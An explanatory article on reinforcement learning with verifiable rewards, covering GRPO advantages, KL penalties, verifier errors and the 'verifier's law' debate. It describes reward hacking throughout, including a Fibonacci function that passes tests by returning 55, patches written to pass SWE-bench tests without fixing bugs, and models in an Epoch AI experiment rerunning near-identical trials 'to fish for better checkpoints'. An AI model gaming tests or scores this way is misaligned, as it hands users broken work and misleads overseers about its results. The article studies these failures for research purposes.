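# Verifiable Outcomes in Reinforcement Learning and Auxiliary Metrics Against Reward Hacking

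## Reinforcement learning with automatic checks

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by letting it act, scoring its actions, and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers of language models use these methods late in training, after the model has learned to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. The model receives a task, writes an answer and gets a score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, the score comes from an automatic check, in which a program compares the answer to a maths problem with an answer key or runs the model's code against a set of tests. The check can run millions of times because no person has to read the answers.

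An automatic check covers only part of what its designers want. Code can pass every test and still be wrong, and training that rewards passing the tests will then make the wrong code more common. Researchers use the term reward hacking for raising the score in ways that fail the task. One response is to track auxiliary metrics, which are measurements recorded during training but kept out of the reward, and see whether they improve along with the reward. How fast hacking spreads and what these metrics can reveal about it both depend on how the check's result is used to update the model.

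### One training step

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a response, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. The model is therefore a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Training changes the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, and so moves probability from some responses to others.

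*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a small example of automatic grading. The prompt asks for a Python function fib(n) that returns the nth Fibonacci number, with fib(0) = 0 and fib(1) = 1. Each later number is the sum of the two before it (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on). A unit test runs code on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. The three unit tests in this example check that fib(0) equals 0, fib(1) equals 1 and fib(10) equals 55. A response earns a reward of 1 if it passes all three tests and 0 otherwise.

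In a training step on this prompt, the policy first generates a group of responses, say eight. Each response is called a rollout, meaning one sampled attempt from the prompt to the final answer. The rollouts differ because the policy picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. The training software stores the probability the policy gave each token it picked. Then the verifier, in this case the script that runs the three tests, returns a verdict on each rollout. The software converts the eight verdicts into eight numbers called advantages, which are positive for rollouts that did better than the group's average and negative for those that did worse. It then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the better rollouts more probable and those of the worse rollouts less probable. The next step samples its rollouts from the updated policy.

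Nobody gives the model a correct program. The only information about Fibonacci numbers that reaches the parameters comes from the prompt and the verdicts.

The software limits each update by clipping. For each token, it divides the new probability by the stored one, and it stops pushing once that ratio has moved about 20% in the direction of the push. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a field guide built on small training runs, attributes much of a run's stability to clipping, and notes that writing the rollouts takes most of the time while scoring them usually takes little. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, reports a run with 32 questions per step, 16 rollouts per question and 10,400 steps, or more than five million verdicts.

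### The group-relative advantage

A reward of 1 means little on a prompt that the policy always solves, so the advantage needs a baseline. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict what reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped that network and used the rest of the group as the baseline, under the name Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The advantage of a rollout is

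advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

where the standard deviation measures how much the rewards in the group differ from one another.

Suppose three of the eight Fibonacci programs pass, so the mean reward is 0.375. When rewards are only 0 or 1, the standard deviation for a group of G rollouts, k of which pass, is √(k(G − k))/G, which here is √15/8, about 0.484. Each passing program therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, about −0.77. The eight advantages add up to zero. As *OR Else* (2026) mentions, the exact figures depend on the convention for the standard deviation. Software that divides by 7 instead of 8 inside the square root gives +1.21 and −0.72.

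In this basic form, every token of a rollout gets the rollout's advantage, so a pointless comment in an accepted program gets the same +1.29 as the code that solves the problem.

Rare successes get a larger push. If only one program in eight passes, its advantage is +2.65, and the seven failures get −0.38 each. This is useful when the lone success is a real solution to a hard problem, but a fluke or a trick gets an equally large push because the formula uses only the rewards, not how the program passed.

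When all eight rollouts in a group pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Each rollout has a direction in which the parameters could move to make it more likely. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the update from one prompt is the average direction of the accepted rollouts minus the average direction of the rejected ones, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This multiplier is largest when the group splits evenly and falls to zero when all the rollouts pass or all fail.

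Unanimous groups are common. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, a group of G rollouts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight rollouts, that is under 1% for a prompt the policy solves half the time and about 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates. Verma explains that as the policy improves, more prompts produce unanimous success while the hardest still produce unanimous failure, and the reward curve flattens, which can easily be mistaken for the end of learning. Verma also recounts almost stopping a run on competition maths because 70% of its steps showed zero reward, although the model was learning steadily from the others.

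Developers work around this in several ways. According to Lambert, many keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO, trains only on groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects to dividing by the standard deviation, because this weights questions differently depending on their difficulty. Its variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves the division out.

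Another remedy is partial credit, such as rewarding the fraction of tests passed, so that two failed attempts can get different scores. But wrong code can then get most of the reward. On the Fibonacci tests, a function that returns its input passes fib(0) and fib(1) but fails fib(10), so it gets two-thirds of the reward without adding any numbers.

### From human preferences to verifiable rewards

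Before RLVR, the reward for a language model usually came from people's opinions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models. Contractors wrote example answers, and the model learned to imitate them. Contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings. Finally, PPO trained the first model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. This approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

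RLHF suits requests such as "explain opportunity cost", one of Lambert's examples, where a reader judges clarity and helpfulness and there is no answer key. Its weakness is that the reward model only predicts people's preferences, so training can find answers that it overrates. RLVR keeps the same training loop but replaces the reward model with an automatic check. For example, if the task is to add up the primes below 20, the check tests whether the answer is 77, which doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

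Lambert says that rewarding correct answers is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning, and several groups had tried versions of it on language models from 2022 onwards. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe on which Lambert worked, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The team had planned to say "ground truth" rewards, but that term is less accurate because a checkable task need not have a single true answer. Many different programs can pass the same tests, for example. *Tulu 3* used PPO to train on about 30,000 prompts, which were maths problems and instructions with constraints that a program can check. A verified response received a reward of 10, and any other response received 0.

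*DeepSeekMath* first used GRPO with a learned reward model, but the algorithm and the source of the reward are separate choices. *DeepSeek-R1* combined GRPO with automatic checks and made the combination famous in early 2025. Its first model, R1-Zero, began as a plain text-predicting model and was trained with reinforcement learning without first seeing worked examples of reasoning. Its average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek-AI chose not to use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had observed that they were open to reward hacking in large-scale training. RLVR now underpins most open reasoning models, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors.

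### What a check stands for

Gupta and Joshi sort verifiers by what they compare a response with. Answer checkers extract the final answer and match it against a reference, so they have to treat "1/2" and "0.5", for instance, as the same number. Execution-based checkers run the response, such as by running a program through a test suite or checking a formal proof with a proof checker like Lean. Model-based verifiers, also called judges, are language models that grade a response. All of these verifiers make mistakes, at rates that vary greatly with the task and the configuration.

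The proxy reward is the quantity that training raises, which in the Fibonacci example is the chance of passing three tests. The true objective is what the designers want, in this case a function that returns the right number for every n. No finite list of tests covers every n. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designers care about valid reasoning as well as the final answer, accepting a correct answer reached through flawed steps is also a verifier error.

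A program that returns 0 for 0, 1 for 1, and 55 for anything else passes all three tests but is wrong for almost every input. This is a false positive, a wrong response that the verifier accepts. A false negative is a correct response that the verifier rejects. If the test author mistakenly entered 89, the value of fib(11), as the expected result for fib(10), every correct program would fail, and only wrong programs that return 89 for fib(10) could pass. That one error would cause both false negatives and false positives.

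GRPO treats a false positive like any other success. If two of the three accepted programs in the earlier group were real solutions and the third was the 55 program, all three would get +1.29. More generally, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, write the expected reward, leaving false negatives aside, as the probability of a correct response plus the probability of an accepted wrong one. The reward is the same however the total is divided between the two. A policy that passes the tests 40% of the time, always with correct programs, has an expected reward of 0.4. A policy that writes a correct program 30% of the time and the 55 program another 60% of the time has an expected reward of 0.9. Training that moved from the first policy to the second would look like a success on the reward curve, even though the model would be writing fewer correct programs.

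This is a case of Goodhart's law, which Lambert quotes in its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." When people write programs to compute Fibonacci numbers, passing three tests is decent evidence that a program is correct, because they are unlikely to get an answer like 55 by accident. The evidence weakens once training rewards passing, because training then favours any program that passes, correct or not. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. A policy that has learned to write programs around the visible tests may generalise this unwanted behaviour, doing it just as well on new prompts with visible tests.

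An older protection against this kind of drift is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. The training software keeps a copy of an earlier model, usually the starting one, as a reference, and maximises

reward − β × KL divergence of the policy from the reference

where β sets the price of moving away. *DeepSeekMath* describes the penalty as the standard way to limit over-optimisation of a reward model. The reasoning is that the starting model writes sensible text, so a policy that stays near it should keep doing so.

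Suppose the starting model writes the 55 program once in a thousand rollouts. A policy that always writes it has a divergence of about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. With β at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty is 0.28 against a reward of 1. With β at 0.001, as in *DeepSeek-R1*, it is less than 0.01. These figures are only indicative because GRPO rescales its rewards. The penalty would be a tenth as large for a correct program that the starting model already writes half the time, so it favours real solutions when the model can already produce them. On a problem that the model cannot yet solve, the penalty does little to prevent the trick.

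In *Tulu 3*, weakening the penalty by lowering β let the policy move further from its starting point and usually reduced its average score across benchmarks, even though the rewards came from automatic checks. Many later reasoning models were nevertheless trained without the penalty. Lambert attributes this to longer training runs, in which developers wanted the policy to explore freely, and to rewards that had become less prone to over-optimisation. The second reason depends on the quality of the verifier and would not hold for one as weak as the three Fibonacci tests. *DeepSeek-R1* kept a small penalty but replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the distance from the original model could keep growing.

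## Cheap verification and where reinforcement learning succeeds

The three Fibonacci tests make a weak verifier, but running them takes almost no time. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. This explains much of the success of reinforcement learning in maths and code. It is less well supported as a general rule, because maths and code have other advantages, such as plenty of written material to learn from, and most of the tasks used to measure AI progress were chosen because they were easy to check.

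### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

Some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve, a property Wei calls asymmetry of verification. Sudoku is one example. A player may make many false starts while filling the nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Checking a finished grid only requires looking over 27 groups of nine digits and confirming that the printed clues are still in place.

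Other tasks have little or no asymmetry. To check the sum of two 900-digit numbers, a person more or less has to add them again. Sometimes checking is harder than producing the answer. A writer can finish an essay faster than a fact-checker can trace all its claims. Anyone can propose a diet in one sentence (Wei's example is eating only bison and broccoli), but it takes years to find out whether it is good for people in general.

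Wei lists five conditions that make it easier to train AI on a task:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: a verdict takes seconds.
3. Scale: many verdicts can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict follows the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Graded reward: the check can rank many solutions to the same problem instead of only passing or failing them.

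Four of the tasks compare as follows.

| Condition | Sudoku | Competition problem with an answer key | Fact-checking an essay | Judging a diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| Speed | Under a second | Under a second | Hours | Years |
| Scale | Almost unlimited | Almost unlimited | Depends on the supply of fact-checkers | Depends on the supply of volunteers |
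| Low noise | Exact | Nearly exact | Moderate | Poor |
| Graded reward | Only roughly | No | Yes, by the share of claims that hold up | Yes, by the average effect on health |

Checking against an answer key is not quite exact because a wrong method can reach the right number. On the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a blind guess is right once in a thousand attempts on average. Graded reward works poorly for Sudoku because a grid with 25 of its 27 rows, columns and boxes correct may still be far from the solution.

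Wei acknowledges that most benchmarks also fail the graded-reward condition, but argues that averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems produces a continuous score. That score is useful for comparing two models, but it is little help in a training step on one hard problem. If all eight rollouts fail, GRPO gets no learning signal from that problem, even if the average over the other problems is rising smoothly.

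### Paying for the check in advance

How easily a task can be checked depends partly on what people have prepared. Checking an answer to a competition problem may mean solving the problem again, but a program with an answer key only has to compare two numbers. Wei makes the same point about LeetCode, a website of programming exercises that come with tests. Reading a stranger's code for mistakes is tedious, but someone who has written good tests can reuse them on every later attempt.

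*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, describes a way to collect such tests in bulk from GitHub, a website where programmers share and revise code. When programmers fix a reported bug there, they often submit new tests with the repair. The Qwen Team's software separates the tests from the repair and restores the broken code for the model to fix. It accepts the tests as a verifier only if they fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code. The team says this check doesn't guarantee that the tests match the written instruction the model receives.

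Preparation helps less with other tasks. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, another of Wei's examples, a list of famous players is enough to check most answers, but someone still has to look up the obscure ones. Researchers can't prepare an answer key for the diet. They could measure cholesterol after six weeks instead of illness after ten years, but that would show only how the diet affects cholesterol, not how it affects illness.

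### The cost of a million verdicts

A training run of 1,000 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, needs 1,024,000 verdicts. If each verdict costs a hundredth of a cent, the checking costs about $100. If each costs $50, which might buy an hour of a skilled person's time, the checking costs about $51 million and takes roughly 500 people a year of full-time work.

Real runs are often this large or larger. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on maths for 1,000 steps, with 128 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem, which also comes to 1,024,000 verdicts. The *DeepSeek-R1* run needed about five times as many.

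Writing tests once and reusing them throughout training lowers the cost of each verdict considerably. Suppose an engineer spends $200 worth of time writing tests for each of 1,000 programming problems. The total is $200,000, which is a lot for a small laboratory, but over a run with about a million verdicts it comes to about 20 cents per verdict.

The speed of verification matters as well as its price. Each training step samples its rollouts from the policy that the previous step produced, so the steps must run in sequence. In a run of 1,000 steps, if all the verdicts within a step run in parallel and each takes five seconds, checking adds less than an hour and a half. If each verdict requires a five-year diet trial, the run takes 5,000 years, even with unlimited money and volunteers.

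### Faithfulness and robustness

Wei's low-noise condition requires the verdict to track the quality of the solution, but it doesn't define which solutions count. *The Verification Horizon* is more specific and rates verifiers on three dimensions. Scalability is whether developers can produce the signal with few enough resources to use it in training. Faithfulness is how fully the signal reflects what the user wants. Robustness is whether the verdicts stay reliable on varied and adversarial responses, and as the policy keeps improving against them.

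A developer who tries out a verifier before training can easily miss the difference between faithfulness and robustness. The three Fibonacci tests would probably work well on a hundred students' programs, but that doesn't show how well they will work on the programs that training finds.

According to the Qwen Team, most existing verifiers have only two of three qualities: scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Unit tests are scalable and fairly robust, but they check only a small part of what the user wants. Language-model judges are scalable and can be faithful, but a stronger policy can exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but they cost too much to supply a million verdicts. Some unit tests are less robust than this rating suggests, since returning a single constant is enough to pass the Fibonacci tests.

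### Verifier's law

Wei turns the five conditions into "verifier's law": the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Neither ease nor verifiability has a unit, so "proportional" can only mean that one rises with the other. The prediction about solvable tasks is hard to refute because a defender can say that any unsolved task is impossible or that AI needs more time. But Wei does give a rough timeline, and expects AI to solve the solvable problems that meet all five conditions within a few years.

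The law depends on three premises: training increases whatever it rewards, this requires a very large number of verdicts, and easily obtained verdicts track the real goal. People who expect RLVR to produce generally capable models also assume that skill learned on checked tasks carries over to unchecked ones.

Training can raise the reward only if the policy sometimes earns it. A computer can check a proposed factorisation of the product of two large primes almost instantly by multiplying the factors, but this doesn't help a policy that never finds them, because every attempt gets zero reward. If a model solves a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts, a run of 1,024,000 rollouts will contain about 100 successes. At a rate of once in a billion, the same run will almost certainly contain none. Chen and colleagues discarded problems on which every attempt failed, reasoning that such problems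 usually exceed the model's ability and give little useful signal.

Developers can work around this by starting with easier problems or by rewarding partial progress, which is one reason Wei includes graded reward as a condition. But these methods also need a starting model with some ability, most of which comes from the earlier training on text. A model can therefore fail to learn a task even when the task is perfectly verifiable.

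People also don't have to supply all million verdicts, because a reward model can learn from a limited number of human judgements, as in RLHF. If specialists gave 20,000 judgements at $50 each, they would cost $1 million, and a reward model trained on them could score the remaining responses for very little money. A language model that grades responses against a written list of criteria can serve the same purpose. On this view, a task may lack a cheap check only because no one has built one yet.

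That objection weakens the argument from cost, but it makes the premise that the cheap verdict tracks the goal more important. The reward model learned from 20,000 judgements on a certain range of answers. Training then moves the policy towards whatever scores well, including answers unlike any that the specialists saw. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned rewards for its reasoning tasks because policies can exploit them in this way. So a reward model can give the developer enough verdicts but too few trustworthy ones. It may still be worth using for a short run in which the policy doesn't move far.

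### Verdicts compared with worked examples

Developers who lack a verifier can instead buy worked solutions and train the model to imitate them. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach mathematically with verifier-based training. Starting from the same base model, one model learns from n correct solutions by an expert, while the other learns only from verdicts on n of its own attempts.

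In this theory, a model may write at most H tokens per problem. It earns nothing until it reaches a correct solution and then one point for every remaining token, so a model that solves the problem early scores higher. Setlur and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, imitation falls short of the best achievable score by an amount that grows at least as fast as H/√n. A simple verifier-based method falls short by no more than about H/n. If the amount of data grows in step with the token budget, so that n = H, these become

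imitation: H/√H = √H

verifier-based: H/H = 1

The formulas leave out constant factors, so only the growth rates are meaningful. When the token budget grows a hundredfold, from 100 to 10,000, the shortfall from imitation grows tenfold, while that of the verifier-based method stays roughly the same.

The gap arises because some correct solutions reach the answer directly, while others include thousands of tokens of digression first. The imitator has to reproduce this mixture with no signal that the short solutions are better, whereas the verifier-based learner gets that signal from its rewards.

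The proof requires that the base model's attempts vary in score and that the model has a reasonable chance of producing an attempt somewhat better than its own average. Setlur and colleagues call the second requirement anti-concentration, and it makes precise the idea that a model must sometimes succeed before reinforcement learning can help it. They report that common pre-trained models meet both requirements. In their maths experiments with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, the verifier-based methods performed better, and their advantage grew with the token budget.

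The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It proves that training with verdicts outperforms training without them by this margin for some base models, and it considers only experts that are statistically close to the base model. It therefore doesn't settle what happens when a small model is trained to copy a much stronger one, as many developers do. It also compares the two kinds of training on the same kind of task, so it has little bearing on verifier's law, which is about differences between tasks.

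### When checking becomes harder than producing

The assumption that an easily computed verdict tracks the goal is weakest in programming, the field that seemed to suit it best. *The Verification Horizon* claims that checking a solution used to be easier than producing one, but that this is reversing for coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands to complete programming tasks. Agents can now produce complicated programs without much difficulty, and reliably checking that a program does what the user wanted is harder.

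The Qwen Team's main reason is that people never write down everything they want. A customer who orders a booking system may not realize that it should refuse double bookings until it accepts one. Nobody can list all such omissions in advance, so no test suite covers them all.

Wei uses a similar task as an example of the opposite. Wei writes that building a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but any layperson can quickly check whether it works. The disagreement is largely about what "works" means. A visitor can see in a minute that photos upload, but not whether deleted photos are gone from the servers or whether the site will cope when a million people log in at once. Checking the visible behaviour still takes much less work than building the site, but checking everything the owner cares about may not.

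The paper also cites Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. According to the theorem, no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given nontrivial property. This supports the paper's argument less than it seems to, because the theorem only rules out a single method that works for all programs, and people do prove that particular programs are correct. Even if a method could prove correctness for every program, it would be hard to state what the user wants.

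The Qwen Team built an agent to judge whether each task's instruction was clear and whether its tests matched the instruction, then compared the agent's judgements with those of human annotators. The version that was best at judging the match scored 81 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both false alarms and misses, and 91 on judging clarity. Judging the match is harder because the agent has to work out from the code what the tests cover.

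If the Qwen Team is right, verifier's law can still hold. It would predict rapid progress on the parts of programming that tests capture and slower progress on the rest. But the team's view counts against treating a whole field as verifiable just because some of its tasks come with tests. The team also concludes that no fixed verifier stays adequate as the policy improves, so developers have to keep rebuilding the verifier.

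### Skills that carry over to unchecked work

Wei predicts a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much better at verifiable tasks than at others, and does not expect training on maths and code to carry over fully to history, management and medicine. If it did, the shortage of easy checks in those fields would matter much less, and verifier's law would be a poor guide to what AI can do, because models would improve at tasks whether or not anyone could check them.

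Chen and colleagues tested how far skill carries over between solving maths problems and judging whether a solution is right. They trained three small models with reinforcement learning to solve problems, then asked them to judge solutions written by another model. The smallest model's accuracy as a judge barely changed, from 45.6% to 46.0%. The middle one's fell from 59.8% to 55.2%, and the largest one's rose from 64.5% to 68.8%. When they trained the models on judging instead, judging accuracy rose for all three, to 62.3%, 65.7% and 69.5%.

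Skill carried over better in the other direction. Models trained only to judge their own solutions became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, the largest model solved 38.4% of problems after learning to judge and 38.9% after learning to solve, and the judging version used about a quarter as many tokens. These models were small and tested only on maths, so the percentages may not hold for larger models or other subjects. Still, if practice at solving maths problems doesn't reliably improve a model's judgement of maths solutions, we can't assume that it improves judgement elsewhere.

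Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the organisation's standard for its employees. This fits the idea that benchmark skill carries over only partly to real work. It could equally mean that the models lacked background knowledge that office work needs, so it doesn't show that verifiability is the cause.

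### The record on benchmarks

Wei's main evidence for the law is the history of benchmarks. Most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify, and AI has solved most of them. But Wei also says that nearly every popular benchmark of the past ten years meets the first four conditions, and that a benchmark that failed them would struggle to become popular. The history therefore shows that AI solves many verifiable tasks, but it includes few of the hard-to-verify tasks needed to test the law's claim that AI solves verifiable tasks more easily than others.

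Accounts of AI's scientific successes have a similar bias. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that carry out research, find that the clearest audited successes pair a language model with an automatic verifier, as the law predicts. But a success is only clear and audited if someone can check it. If an AI system had a good idea for reorganising a hospital, confirming it might take a decade, and until then the idea wouldn't appear in a survey of confirmed successes.

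Some models have improved on maths benchmarks when trained with random rewards, so a rise in scores after training on verdicts isn't always due to the verdicts. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a large gain on the AIME, which is much better evidence that training on accurate, easily obtained verdicts works. But this result covers one highly verifiable task and doesn't compare it with a harder-to-verify one.

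### Search and machine-checked proofs

Wei calls Google's AlphaEvolve perhaps the best public example of what easy verification makes possible. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the system bases further proposals on the better versions. One problem it has worked on is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. A computer can check any proposed arrangement quickly, and a smaller outer hexagon is always better, so the problem meets all five conditions.

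A learner that does well on one problem and no others has usually just memorised something. Wei points out that failing on other problems doesn't matter when the one problem is valuable and unsolved, because a single solution is the whole aim. AlphaEvolve has produced several mathematical and practical innovations this way.

AlphaEvolve, however, uses its scores to select programs, not to update the language model's parameters. Because the checking happens during the search for an answer, AlphaEvolve's success supports the claim about training less directly than the claim that easy verification helps AI solve problems. Ding and colleagues mention other systems that are more relevant to training. AlphaTensor learned through reinforcement learning to find faster ways to multiply matrices, and it accepted only algebraically valid methods. Several theorem-proving systems, including the DeepSeek-Prover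 models, have used a proof checker's results for both training and search.

The most striking successes with exact checks are recent. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a broad range of new results on open problems in mathematics, including Lean versions of many of the proofs. Lean is a proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results, so readers don't have to trust the model that wrote an accepted proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

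OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) attributes the results to an internal frontier model. A Lean proof doesn't show how the model that wrote it learned mathematics. One model might have trained on feedback from millions of Lean checks and another mostly on ordinary mathematical writing, and both could write proofs that Lean accepts. Either could also use Lean while working, by submitting a draft, reading the error message and trying again. The October results are strong evidence that AI can succeed on very hard problems that have an exact check, but the proofs don't show how much of that success came from training on such checks.

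The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. OpenAI revised fourteen others the same day. Lean rejects a step that doesn't follow, but in an ordinary manuscript a careful reader has to notice it. A model that writes hundreds of pages of mathematics can easily produce more than its readers can check, a difficulty the Qwen Team also describes for code.

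### Uneven results in AI research

AI research is a useful test because it combines work that is easy to check, such as getting a program to run, with work that is not, such as deciding which idea deserves a month of computing time. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which two models had to invent a training technique. Their results were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access, and had to beat a strong existing method.

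Neither came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains that didn't come from the method itself. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

The task meets Wei's conditions poorly, so the experiment is not a clear counterexample to the law, even though the goal was a measurable score. Testing a training technique requires a training run, which is slow and uses a lot of compute, so 3,000 hours of processor time allow only a limited number of tests. The same technique also scores differently from one run to the next. Both models exploited this noise by repeating nearly identical runs until chance made a useless method look better, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The experiment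 does count against a looser claim in Wei's essay, that AI will solve anything people can measure.

Having the idea was only part of the difficulty. Owen and Bye also tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, but still fell short of the original result.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that agents now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but argues that such tasks leave out much of what researchers do. In its two case studies, agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both pieces of research. Two cases are few, but the law would predict this split between engineering and research.

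*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates how often agents succeed at the tasks that the company's researchers give them. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in October, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may not explain all of the rise.

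Success also varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. Verifiability doesn't seem to explain this gap. Serving code is relatively easy to test, since an engineer can compare its output with that of an existing version and measure how fast it runs. It is often less clear whether an agent monitoring a training run flagged problems at the right times. The simplest explanation is that writing serving code is harder, which suggests that difficulty can affect success more than verifiability does.

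OpenAI's method also limits what we can learn from such figures about unverifiable work. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) counted successes only among tasks for which an automated classifier could find a definite outcome. This excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which are likely to include much of the work that is hardest to check. Even among the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, more than half needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI updated its methods for the November comparison.

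Researchers' impressions fit the law better than the category figures do. According to The Rundown AI, the OpenAI staff interviewed for the November report still criticised the agents' research judgement. The same article describes an assessment of Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator. METR found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and that AI assistance with the research probably explained most of the acceleration. Those gains may not extend to research with vaguer goals. METR measured progress where it could, so its assessment, like the benchmark record, has no comparable figure for tasks without a clear outcome.

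A fairer test of the law would first rate a wide range of tasks for verifiability and then track how fast AI improves at each. Epoch AI has compiled part of the data for such a test in a taxonomy that divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far Epoch's staff think current AI automates it. If other people rated the same tasks for verifiability without seeing those scores, researchers could compare the two sets of ratings. They would also have to account for how much has been written about each task and how hard developers have tried to train models on it. Otherwise, programming would appear to support the law even if easy checking was not the reason AI does well at it.

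## Verifier errors and what training does with them

Answer checkers, test suites and proof checkers all make mistakes, although verifier's law assumes that easily obtained verdicts are mostly right. The harm depends less on the number of mistakes than on whether the policy can learn to produce responses that the verifier wrongly accepts. Random mistakes mostly slow training down, but a mistake that the policy can trigger reliably may stop it from improving or destroy skills it already had.

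### Answer checkers

Programs that check maths answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the maths answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accept 35% to 58% of correct answers.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measured which correct answers checkers reject. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a space or a full stop. Rejecting such a rewrite is certainly an error, so nobody has to judge the case. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them were settings of the same software library, yet they disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in the library's default setting, and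 few of the failures involved difficult notation.

Models produce some of these rewrites more often than others, so the percentages are not the error rates of a training run. They do show that a benchmark score can depend heavily on a setting that papers rarely report.

One configuration also produced false positives because it accepted any number within 0.01% of the reference, such as 10,001 for 10,000. It accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller, so the 16.0% average over Xin's sample matches the rate in neither group. This error would never occur on the AIME, where no answer exceeds 999.

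### Test suites

Test suites more often accept wrong code. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which models fix real bugs in open-source Python projects, and tests decide whether a fix counts. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model attempt 49 of the benchmark's tasks by writing patches (code changes) meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran the passing patches alongside the programmers' own fixes and counted only the patches that behaved differently from those fixes.

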